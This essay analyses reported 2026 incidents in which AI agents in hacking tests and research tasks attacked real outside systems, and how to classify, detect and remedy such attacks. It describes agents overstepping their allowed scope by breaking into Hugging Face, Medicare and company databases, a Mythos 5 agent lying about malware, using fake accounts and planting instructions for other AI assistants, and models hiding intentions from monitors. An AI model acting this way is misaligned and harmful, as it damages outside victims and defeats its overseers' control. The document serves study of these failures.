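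Several writers on security and technology have focused less on the model than on OpenAI and the systems around the model. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach finds explanations based on the model alone weak, because the model depends on a larger system of tools, permissions and security controls. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after an experiment got out of hand, and asks why OpenAI does not face charges. Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

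Much evidence supports this view. OpenAI tested hacking agents, without safety filters, on a network that had an indirect route to the internet. Its staff knew by 27 June that agents were misusing the package server, and let the test continue. The company concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response. It estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI could not have fixed server flaws that nobody knew about, but if the test network had had no route to the internet, its security would not have depended on a flawless server. The company now bars its riskiest tests from any direct or indirect internet connection, though work that needs web pages can use a controlled store of them.

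Poor containment explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they tried. A sealed network would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had a model that had learned to break through barriers when a task went badly. If OpenAI had trained that habit out of the model, the weak network would probably not have led to harm outside the company. A developer that can't be sure either measure will work on its own has good reason to want both.

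### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff chose to run the test and supplied its tasks. They switched off the filters, gave the agents a shared server and paid for days of computing. The agents chose Hugging Face as a target, found the ways in and carried out the intrusion.

No person approved any step of the intrusion, but the agents sometimes asked one another for approval. One agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it could write to a researcher for permission to see a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

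Two human decisions came close to approving the attack. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and on 7 July OpenAI allowed hacking tests to resume. Stopping the tests on either date might well have prevented the attack. But the people who made those decisions thought the test was confined to their own network, and none of them approved an attack on Hugging Face.

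## Other unordered attacks by AI agents in 2026

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. It found three by the next day and a fourth in August. The earliest dates from January, before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 28 July, the UK's AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests were attacking real people. In September, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website in June.

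### False identities in a British test, July

UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new cyber range with an older one. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words related to its task. It found a real open-source project, apparently mistook it for part of the test, and proposed a change that contained malicious code. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline of the run, which lasted more than 34 hours. When someone publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second false account to vouch for the code, timing the message to look like independent support. It also emailed the project's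 two maintainers under invented names and planted instructions meant to mislead other people's AI coding assistants.

A human maintainer refused the change. A member of the public ran some of the agent's code, but in an isolated environment, so the agent gained only brief access to that environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. An agent in the Hugging Face attack had dropped a similar idea, but this agent acted on it. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

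The agents attacked outsiders using internet access that AISI had given them so that they could download tools, not by escaping from a sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' hacking filters, as was standard in its hacking tests. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, but agents with correct instructions attacked outsiders too.

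Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from the published prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. That is a fair reading of the prompt, but loopholes can't be the whole explanation, because in later experiments Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so counting runs is better than counting actions, but it is still misleading. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes nine of the runs with attacks to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21%). That leaves one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. Mythos 5's nine runs were not all independent. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*,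 one agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that other agents could use it, and later agents reused what it had left behind. The lack of attacks by the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that attacked outsiders in 10% of its runs would have a 39% chance of making no attacks in nine runs.

### Anthropic's four incidents

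Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports seven runs in four incidents, each with a different model. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company, with no set limits on where it could look.

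Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, which happened to share its name with a real company's website. In each of four runs, it attacked the real company, recognised that the company was real and carried on. The model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this as the most serious impact of the first three cases.

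Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open a registry account, and it tried to get money for a phone number so it could register one, then found an email service that required less. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.

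An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the intended one, and broke into a company's web application. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet it was using was real, and had wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake. Anthropic at first found this encouraging, but the model usually carried on attacking when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same run.

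In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

### Whether the models took their targets to be real

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. The clearest evidence comes from a test of Mythos 5, in which Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result the original agent had received, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while the original agent had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1% of its actions.

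Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model decided to publish the package. With stronger signs that the network was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test in roughly 45% of replays with or without those stronger signs. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

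*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that AISI ran on the British case. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but with 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

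A warning seems to work better when the model has just read it. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. That may be why the evidence in AISI's summary had so little effect on an agent with up to 50 turns of work ahead of it.

A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains Mythos 5's behaviour only in part, if at all. One weakness of the replays is that they really were simulations, so a model that called them simulations was right. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.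 AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which has not yet appeared.

### Attacks during ordinary research

In the Medicare case, nobody had asked for any hacking. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a government website for Medicare statistics. It exploited a flaw there that let it run commands on the server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

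OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. But Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It notified the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day.

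*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a study by Cable and colleagues at Transluce, an independent laboratory, who examined records from urlquery.net, a service that scans websites. They found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June when agents that could not retrieve data normally began probing the sites that held it for security flaws. The targets were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At the Australian institute, an agent began probing minutes after a security service had blocked a download, and then fetched the same public file from one of the institute's development servers.

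None of the three probes succeeded, so they count as attempted attacks. Cable and colleagues linked two of them to OpenAI's agents by their targets, methods and timing, and found the same pattern of escalation as early as 6 March. The Australian probe and the Medicare breach involved the same institute at about the same time, so they may be connected, and it is safer not to count them as independent cases.

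These cases are important even though the damage was modest. The Medicare case shows that an unordered attack can begin with a question about health spending. In September, Anthropic wrote that its models were unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare agent was another company's model and lacked the safeguards of a public product, so the case does not refute Anthropic's claim about Claude.

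### The conditions compared

| Case | Task | Safeguards | Obstacle on the intended route | What the agent took its target to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | hacking test | off | many tasks unsolved or impossible | real, and often out of bounds |
| AISI | hacking test | off | hard task, some faulty prompts | mostly part of the test |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | hacking test | off | could not abort the task | unclear |
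| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | hacking test | off | trouble reaching the target | real, but part of the test |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | hacking test | off | unclear whether the test had a permitted solution | simulated, with brief doubts |
| Anthropic, research model | hacking test | off | could not reach the target | a replica, then real |
| Medicare | research on spending | usual ones missing | failed to get data elsewhere | unclear |
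| Cable and colleagues | data retrieval | unclear | normal requests failed | unclear |

In most of these cases, the agent met an obstacle, kept trying and had another route available, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop it in time. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case reached the internet by exploiting a flaw, Anthropic's through a connection left open by mistake, and AISI's with permission. Better isolation would have prevented the first two cases, but to prevent the third, AISI would have had to restrict access it had chosen to give.

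Several suspected causes are not necessary for an agent to attack. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real, so an agent does not have to mistake its target for a simulation. Anthropic's agents worked alone, so accomplices are not necessary either. An impossible task probably makes an attack more likely, but some of AISI's agents attacked outsiders when they had the instructions they needed.

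Safeguards were off or reduced in every case where their status is clear. They probably help, since Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents. But part of the pattern arises because the companies looked for these cases mainly in records of tests and training, where such filters are often off.

### Why disclosed cases do not give a frequency

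Anthropic first reported six runs out of 141,006, or one in about 23,500. After widening its search, it had seven runs out of roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The models had not become safer in the meantime. Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts, many from work with no connection to hacking. In AISI's test, the figure was 10 in 122, or one in about 12. A useful rate would count only the runs in which an agent had an opportunity to attack an outsider, and even then

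*disclosed cases = runs with an opportunity × chance of an attack × chance that someone notices × chance of disclosure*

Outsiders can observe only the number of disclosed attacks. If, hypothetically, people notice half of all attacks and disclose half of those, there are four attacks for every disclosed one. If both shares are a tenth, there are 100. There is good reason to think that many attacks go unnoticed. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic's own first search missed the January case. Anthropic also found that a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was at risk.

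Lemieux and Abouzeid add that the public record contains only cases in which something went wrong and somebody chose to publish it. It lacks comparable runs in which an agent met an obstacle and gave up, so it cannot be used to establish which conditions cause attacks either.

Simulated replays avoid some of these problems because researchers know how many replays they ran. In Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These figures estimate how often a model attacks once it is in such a situation, but not how often agents in real use end up in one.

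## Whether these attacks count as misuse or loss of control

Most of these attacks are easy to classify using Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division of AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. The 2025 espionage campaign was misuse, because people used Claude to spy on organisations they had picked. The Hugging Face intrusion was an accident, because OpenAI was trying to get a test score and did not intend a break-in. It may also have been structural, if competition between AI companies explains why OpenAI's containment was so weak.

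The table below shows who filled each of the four roles of a human attacker. The last row is a hypothetical case in which a criminal orders an agent to steal from online shops and leave hospitals alone, but the agent steals from a hospital.

| Case | Goal | Skill | Labour | Approvals | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker advised by a chatbot | person | person, with the chatbot's help | person | person | misuse |
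| GTG-1002 | people | Claude, existing tools, the group's programmers | mostly Claude | people, at the main points | misuse |
| exploit_agent | people, in broad terms | agents, in a system people built | agents | none during the intrusion, according to Google | misuse |
| Hugging Face | people chose the test, agents chose the attack | agents | agents | none for the attack | accident, loss of control |
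| AISI's test | people chose the test, agents chose the outside targets | agents | agents | none for the attacks | accident, loss of control |
| Criminal's agent that exceeds its orders | criminal for the shops, agent for the hospital | agent | agent | none for the hospital | misuse and loss of control |

Whether an attack counts as misuse or loss of control depends little on who supplied the skill and labour or whether anyone approved the steps. Agents supplied the skill and labour in both the exploit_agent case and the Hugging Face intrusion, and apparently nobody approved their steps in either. The first is misuse and the second is loss of control only because somebody wanted French websites attacked and nobody wanted Hugging Face attacked. Outsiders usually cannot directly observe that difference.

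Whether an accident also counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, control is lost only when nobody has a clear path to regaining it. This excludes the Hugging Face accident, because OpenAI stopped its agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) also counts temporary losses. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It cites a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The scale's lowest band, "deviation", covers harm without national-level consequences, and both accidents in the table would probably belong there.

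These attacks also meet the looser definition of loss of control, which is unauthorised action that developers or users fail to prevent or stop. UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July.

Taken literally, however, this definition also covers GTG-1002. Anthropic had not authorised espionage and took up to two weeks to detect it, so it had lost control of how people were using its model, even though the operators had about as much control as they wanted. On this reading, every successful jailbreak is a loss of control, and the term no longer distinguishes loss of control from misuse. The simplest fix is to ask whether the agent went beyond what the people running it had authorised. Claude apparently stayed within the spies' orders, while OpenAI's agents did things OpenAI had not authorised.

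### Agents with a harmless picture of the task

GTG-1002 told Claude that it was testing defences for legitimate security firms. Such pretexts are common, and Google has seen attackers pose as students or researchers to get restricted information from its models. If the agent accepts the story, it treats the task as harmless even though the person intends harm.

Anthropic's own test models had a similar view of their task, because the company had told them they were in a simulation. The spies lied and Anthropic was mistaken, but a model that believed either story would have thought its work was permitted. The agent's beliefs are therefore not enough to distinguish misuse from accident, and the spies' campaign was misuse because of what the spies intended.

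The agent's beliefs still help explain what went wrong. If someone has thoroughly deceived an agent, its training may not be at fault. But Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, treated being able to reach the company's systems as permission to attack them. When Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often. A criminal who lied to such a model would be exploiting a weakness that also causes accidents.

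The software around an agent could therefore help with both by requiring proof, before any attack, that the target's owner had agreed to a test. Neither the spies nor an agent that had gone outside its test would have had such proof. The check would have to be separate from the agent's judgement, since in replays Mythos 5 often attacked even after recognising that its target might be real.

### A criminal's agent that goes beyond its orders

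An agent that chooses its own victims, like the one Symantec caught, may still be following its orders. If a criminal tells an agent to rob any organization with a certain weakness, the order covers a hospital with that weakness, even if the criminal would rather not have robbed it.

The hypothetical criminal forbade stealing from hospitals, so the theft from the shops is plain misuse, but the theft from the hospital is harder to classify. The criminal deliberately contributed to the harm by releasing an agent that steals, but did not want this victim. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees expected many real incidents to fall between misuse and loss of control in this way, with a person assigning a broad task and an agent carrying it out by methods nobody authorised.

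The agent's reason for going to the hospital also matters. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free up storage space and deletes a company's live database. The agent could run the same command for either of two reasons. If it is still trying to free up space, its objective is intact and one action went much too far. If it now aims to destroy data instead, its objective has changed.

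The criminal's agent might likewise break into the hospital because it can reach a shop through the hospital's network. Better limits on its actions could prevent that. If it has instead concluded that hospitals pay larger ransoms, it has replaced the criminal's plan with its own, and would probably look for another route if one were banned. By this standard, most of the agents at Hugging Face were using improper means to pursue the objective they had been given, which was to pass the test. The ones that sacrificed their own tasks to help other agents had moved further from that objective.

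### Competition between companies

Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call a risk structural if replacing the people involved left the danger about the same. The incidents of 2026 fit that description fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran hacking tests without the safeguards used in products, and agents at all three attacked outsiders. Careless staff are unlikely to be the reason this happened at all three.

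Competition is an obvious candidate for the common cause. A company racing its rivals has reason to keep tests running. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within days of the package server's failure, despite the warnings listed in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The evidence that competition caused these decisions is circumstantial, though. AISI, a government body with no product to sell, made a similar mistake. It says it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Competition may have contributed by speeding up that improvement, but testers would have had the same problem if models had improved as fast for another reason.

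eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that after the intrusion, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, despite a possible stock market listing and growing competition. Competition therefore did not make it impossible to slow down, but the company did so only after the intrusion. The timing could mean that competition makes precautions hard to justify until something goes wrong, or only that OpenAI had misjudged the risk.

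Lemieux and Abouzeid also considered whether staff had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. They left this as a hypothesis because one episode at each organisation is not enough to establish a habit. Either explanation would account better for the weak containment than for what the agents did once they were out. The structural and accidental readings of the Hugging Face episode can therefore both be true.

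### Telling ordered from unordered attacks

eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* notes that Hugging Face reported its intruder to law enforcement. Neither company knew at the time that the intruder came from a laboratory's test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the two companies' disclosures, five days apart, described the same intrusion from opposite sides.

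On 20 July, between the two disclosures, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added the case to its public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classed it as an incident because an AI agent had caused a security breach that harmed property. This classification still applied after OpenAI came forward, because it did not depend on who owned the agents or whether anyone had ordered the attack.

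Not knowing who was behind the attack probably made little difference to Hugging Face in the first few days, because it had to close the weaknesses, cancel the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected systems either way. The uncertainty matters more later. A victim that assumes a criminal is responsible may prepare for a ransom demand and never think to ask AI developers whether one of their tests has escaped, although the developer is the one who can switch the agents off. If the victim wrongly assumes that a test has escaped, it may be unprepared when its data goes on sale.

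An agent's individual actions do little to show whether a person is directing it. Bollinger and colleagues asked three specialists how to tell an autonomous AI attacker from a person using AI. The specialists saw almost no difference in single steps, such as the response to a blocked connection. One said that defenders generally don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't help them stop it. Three interviews are limited evidence, and the study appeared in June 2026, before anyone knew of the Hugging Face case.

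The specialists found patterns across a whole attack more promising. Human criminals often buy passwords or tools from one another, while an agent might do everything itself and leave no trace in criminal markets. An agent might also be needlessly thorough. One specialist said that a person hiding code may disguise one function, while an agent would disguise the entire program. None of the specialists trusted timing as a main indicator, since an agent can limit its activity to office hours to look human.

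However, these patterns mostly show whether an agent or a person carried out an attack. exploit_agent could write its own attacks without buying anything, and CyberStrikeAI produced uniform, thorough reports on its Japanese targets, but people apparently ordered both operations.

A mismatch between skill and purpose is a more promising sign. The specialists suggested looking for attackers with the abilities of a state intelligence service and trivial objectives. The agents at Hugging Face fit this description well, since they had administrator-level access but apparently opened only customer data about hacking tests. A thief with that access would probably have taken more. Even this pattern can mislead, though, because a spy who wanted one particular file might also have taken little.

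How much a pattern proves also depends on how common unordered attacks are. If *u* is the share of agent-run intrusions that nobody ordered, *a* the chance that an unordered one shows the mismatch, and *b* the chance that an ordered one does, then

*share of mismatched attacks that are unordered = ua ÷ (ua + (1 − u)b)*

As an invented example, suppose that 60% of unordered attacks show the mismatch and only 3% of ordered ones do. If *u*, the share of agent-run intrusions that are unordered, is 1%, then about 17% of the attacks with a mismatch are unordered. If *u* is 10%, the figure rises to 69%. Nobody knows the real value of *u*, so a victim who sees the mismatch should ask the AI developers about it but keep the police involved for now.

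The agent's instructions are much better evidence. Symantec could tell that its attacker was acting on instructions because the decoy received them. Usually only the person running the agent has the instructions, and a criminal will not hand them over. Even written reasoning found on a captured server could mislead, since an agent working for a spy may write that it is taking part in an authorised test. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies settled the question by comparing credentials and other traces.

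### Keeping the categories, or asking separate questions

The best argument for keeping misuse and loss of control apart is that they call for different remedies. Police can arrest a spy, and a developer can repair a badly designed test. The categories are also clear for five of the six rows in the table, and an investigator can put the criminal's agent in both.

They also help set priorities. Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, is much more worried about human hackers using AI than about AI acting alone, and complains that journalists now call almost any unexpected behaviour hacking. One of the agents that probed the Australian health institute, for example, was trying to get a file that was already public. That agent did look for security flaws, but the complaint is a useful warning against counting every unexpected action as an intrusion.

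In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), adapted from a speech in August, Schneier is more alarmed about AI that hacks without being told to, because people might never find out. The essay also covers loopholes in tax codes and financial rules, where the damage may be harder to see than a break-in. The two views are compatible if attacks that nobody ordered are the smaller danger today but harder to notice.

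The weakness of these categories is that one has to know which category applies before choosing a remedy, and Hugging Face could not know this for days. An alternative is to ask about intent, authorisation and control separately instead of using a single label.

| Case | Did a person intend harm? | Did the agent keep to its user's orders? | Did it keep to the developer's rules? | Could its user stop it? |
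|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker advised by a chatbot | yes | yes | usually not | yes |
| GTG-1002 | yes | apparently | no | yes |
| exploit_agent | yes | apparently | almost certainly not | probably |
| Hugging Face | no | no | no | yes, but OpenAI acted too late |
| AISI's test | no | partly unclear | presumably not | yes, once AISI noticed |
| Criminal's agent | yes | no for the hospital | no | only if the criminal was watching |

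This works for the last row, since a person can intend harm and also lose control of the agent that causes it. It also lets an investigator record what is known and leave the rest open. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face could have recorded that an agent had entered without permission and that nobody yet knew whether a person had intended it.

The entry about AISI's orders is the hardest to fill in. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering, so one can argue that they broke no rule. Schneier's essay explains why this is a weak defence. Someone who asks a friend for coffee does not have to add that the friend should not snatch a cup from a stranger. People always leave such limits unsaid when they give instructions, and an agent that needs every limit spelled out will eventually encounter one that nobody wrote down. Whether an agent exceeded its authority therefore often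 depends on what a reasonable person would have taken for granted.

When investigating a new incident, it seems better to ask separate questions than to classify it as either misuse or loss of control. The old categories are still convenient for statistics and policy, as long as an incident can belong to more than one.

### Deviance without a mind

The criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid would call the agents "deviant". They avoid "criminal" because it implies intent and guilt, and find "misalignment" too narrow because it focuses on the developer rather than the websites, registries and victims that also failed to stop the agents. They define an agent as deviant if it breaks a rule held by a specified party, who may be the user, the developer or an outsider whose systems the agent touched. The definition does not require the agent to believe or want anything.

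This lets them separate who acted from why. They rate the evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as strong, but the evidence about the reason as only medium, because accounts of the agents' motives differ. Anthropic's incidents show why the distinction is useful. The company changed its explanation between July and September, but there was never any doubt about which models had acted.

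The idea works well for the Hugging Face and AISI cases but less well for the rest of the table, partly because Lemieux and Abouzeid left human-directed misuse out of their study. exploit_agent broke its victims' rules while apparently doing exactly what its operators wanted, so whether it was deviant depends on whose rules one uses. The criminal's agent was deviant by its owner's rules when it robbed the hospital, but it would also have been deviant by those rules if it had refused to rob anyone.

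Lemieux and Abouzeid accept this consequence. They discuss a case where Anthropic's agents declined to continue with an experiment, and argue that some departures from orders are worth keeping if people can see them, object to them and overrule them. But this means that calling an act "deviant" doesn't indicate whether it was harmful, although most readers will assume it does. Schneier has a related objection to the phrase "going rogue", which he argues shifts responsibility away from the people who gave the instructions, often the AI companies themselves. "Deviant" could easily have the same effect in a headline.

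### Defining control first

Chin and colleagues start with four requirements for being in control, and control can fail at any of them. A person or organisation must be able to set and change its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way. The goals of the parts it relies on, including any AI agents, must also fit its own well enough.

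This describes the two accidents more exactly than "loss of control" does. In June, OpenAI's staff saw the alert and let the test continue, so the failure was mostly in deciding. AISI failed mostly at sensing, because it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, but it decided and intervened quickly once a general security system detected the unusual traffic. In both cases, the agents' goals also matched the testers' goals poorly.

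Chin and colleagues add that whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The hypothetical criminal may still control whether the scheme makes money but have lost control over who gets robbed. In the espionage campaign, the operators were in control, but Anthropic had lost control over the use of its model and the victims had lost control over their networks.

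The last of these shows a drawback of the definition. Every successful attack takes some control away from the victim, whether a person, a program or an agent carries it out. Chin and colleagues accept that people lost control in this sense long before AI, and that they can lose it without any AI gaining it. Their account therefore does a poor job of separating the first three rows of the table from the others, though it works well for finding the part that failed, once someone has specified whose control is at issue and over what.

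### Remedies for ordered and unordered attacks

A victim's defences work in much the same way against misuse and loss of control. Installing updates, replacing passwords often and limiting what each automated account can do would all hinder a spy, a criminal's agent or an agent that has escaped from a test. SANS Internet Storm Center makes this point about Hugging Face, where the attack relied heavily on exposed credentials.

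Containment also helps with both, though less completely. Early in 2026, the security company Check Point showed that ChatGPT's environment for running code blocked ordinary internet traffic but allowed another kind of message out. An outside attacker could have used the gap to extract a user's data and send in commands, and an agent could have used a similar gap to reach the internet. OpenAI closed the gap in February, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. But a company can contain only the agents it runs, so its containment doesn't stop a criminal who runs an agent at home and wants it to reach the internet.

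Monitoring has the same limit. A company that hosts a model can watch for attacks and cut off access, but nobody can do that for a model on the attacker's own machine. Anthropic's monitoring caught GTG-1002, and AISI's caught its own agent. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and OpenAI requires staff to pause any suspicious activity they cannot explain within 30 minutes. However, Otto reports that exploit_agent combined leading models with ones running locally.

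Some remedies work only on attacks that nobody ordered. Testers can check that a task is solvable, and developers can reward an agent for reporting that it is not. Neither would have stopped GTG-1002, whose agent had no need to cheat. Solvable tasks would also not be enough by themselves. In the experiments in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents committed serious violations on legitimate, solvable tasks when they had lost track of their limits over a long task and a forbidden action was available. Neither condition alone was enough. Reminding the agent of its limits throughout a task would help OpenAI or AISI. It would also have kept the criminal's agent out of the hospital, but it would have made that agent more reliable at stealing for the criminal.

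Other remedies work only against attacks that a person ordered. Companies can vet their customers and train models to refuse harmful requests, but OpenAI and AISI had honest reasons for testing and would have passed any vetting.

Deterrence carries over least to AI agents. It works on someone who expects a penalty and wants to avoid it, and Lemieux and Abouzeid found no sign of this among the agents they studied. A developer can penalise bad behaviour in training, but this may not stop it. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, models penalised for writing down bad intentions learned to hide them and went on misbehaving. Human criminals also change their methods to avoid arrest, but fear of prison makes some of them give up crime. The criminal whose agent robbed a hospital might have been one of them. Nobody at OpenAI planned to attack Hugging Face, so there was no such decision for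 fear of prison to change.

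## Who answers for an attack that no person carried out

Criminal law has the same difficulty as deterrence, because a serious crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The agents at Hugging Face did much of what the Act forbids, but apparently no person had the intention it requires.

### State of mind under the CFAA

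The Act contains several offences, each with its own mental requirement. Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* reproduces the wording of some of them.

| Offence | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | meant to enter without permission | none required |
| Fraud | knowingly entered without permission | meant to defraud |
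| Damage by sending code or commands | knowingly sent them | meant to cause damage |
| Reckless damage | meant to enter without permission | recklessly caused damage |

Recklessness means, roughly, knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that the term could describe a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to hack, and leaves it some connection to the outside world. But the recklessness in this offence concerns the damage, and the defendant must still have meant to enter the computer without permission. If OpenAI's staff were reckless, they were reckless about whether their agents would break into an outsider's computers at all, which the offence does not cover. Cohen and colleagues add that victims can sue under the Act, but a victim who sues has to show a violation, which again raises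 the question of intent.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a Justice Department policy requiring prosecutors to be prepared to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider charging these cases under the Act as it stands.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison describes the acts fairly, but it also adds the missing intent. An employee who used stolen credentials would know what they were doing, and American law can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit on its behalf. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had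 no permission to attack Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether a court would treat such reasoning as the company's knowledge. As of August, according to Cohen and colleagues, no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could claim not to have known they might. This is a strong argument that later companies were aware of the risk, but being aware that something may happen is different from intending it or being practically certain of it.

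The more agents a company tests, the more likely it is that at least one will attack an outsider. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so. A company that tests one agent can expect no attack, while one that tests 20,000 has a 98% chance of at least one. If the second company knew those numbers, it would be nearly certain that some agent would attack somebody, but it wouldn't know which agent or whom.

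### The Morris worm

Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm of 1988, which the Second Circuit described in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, to show how weak network security was. It could enter a computer through flaws in two common programs, through trust between computers, or by guessing passwords.

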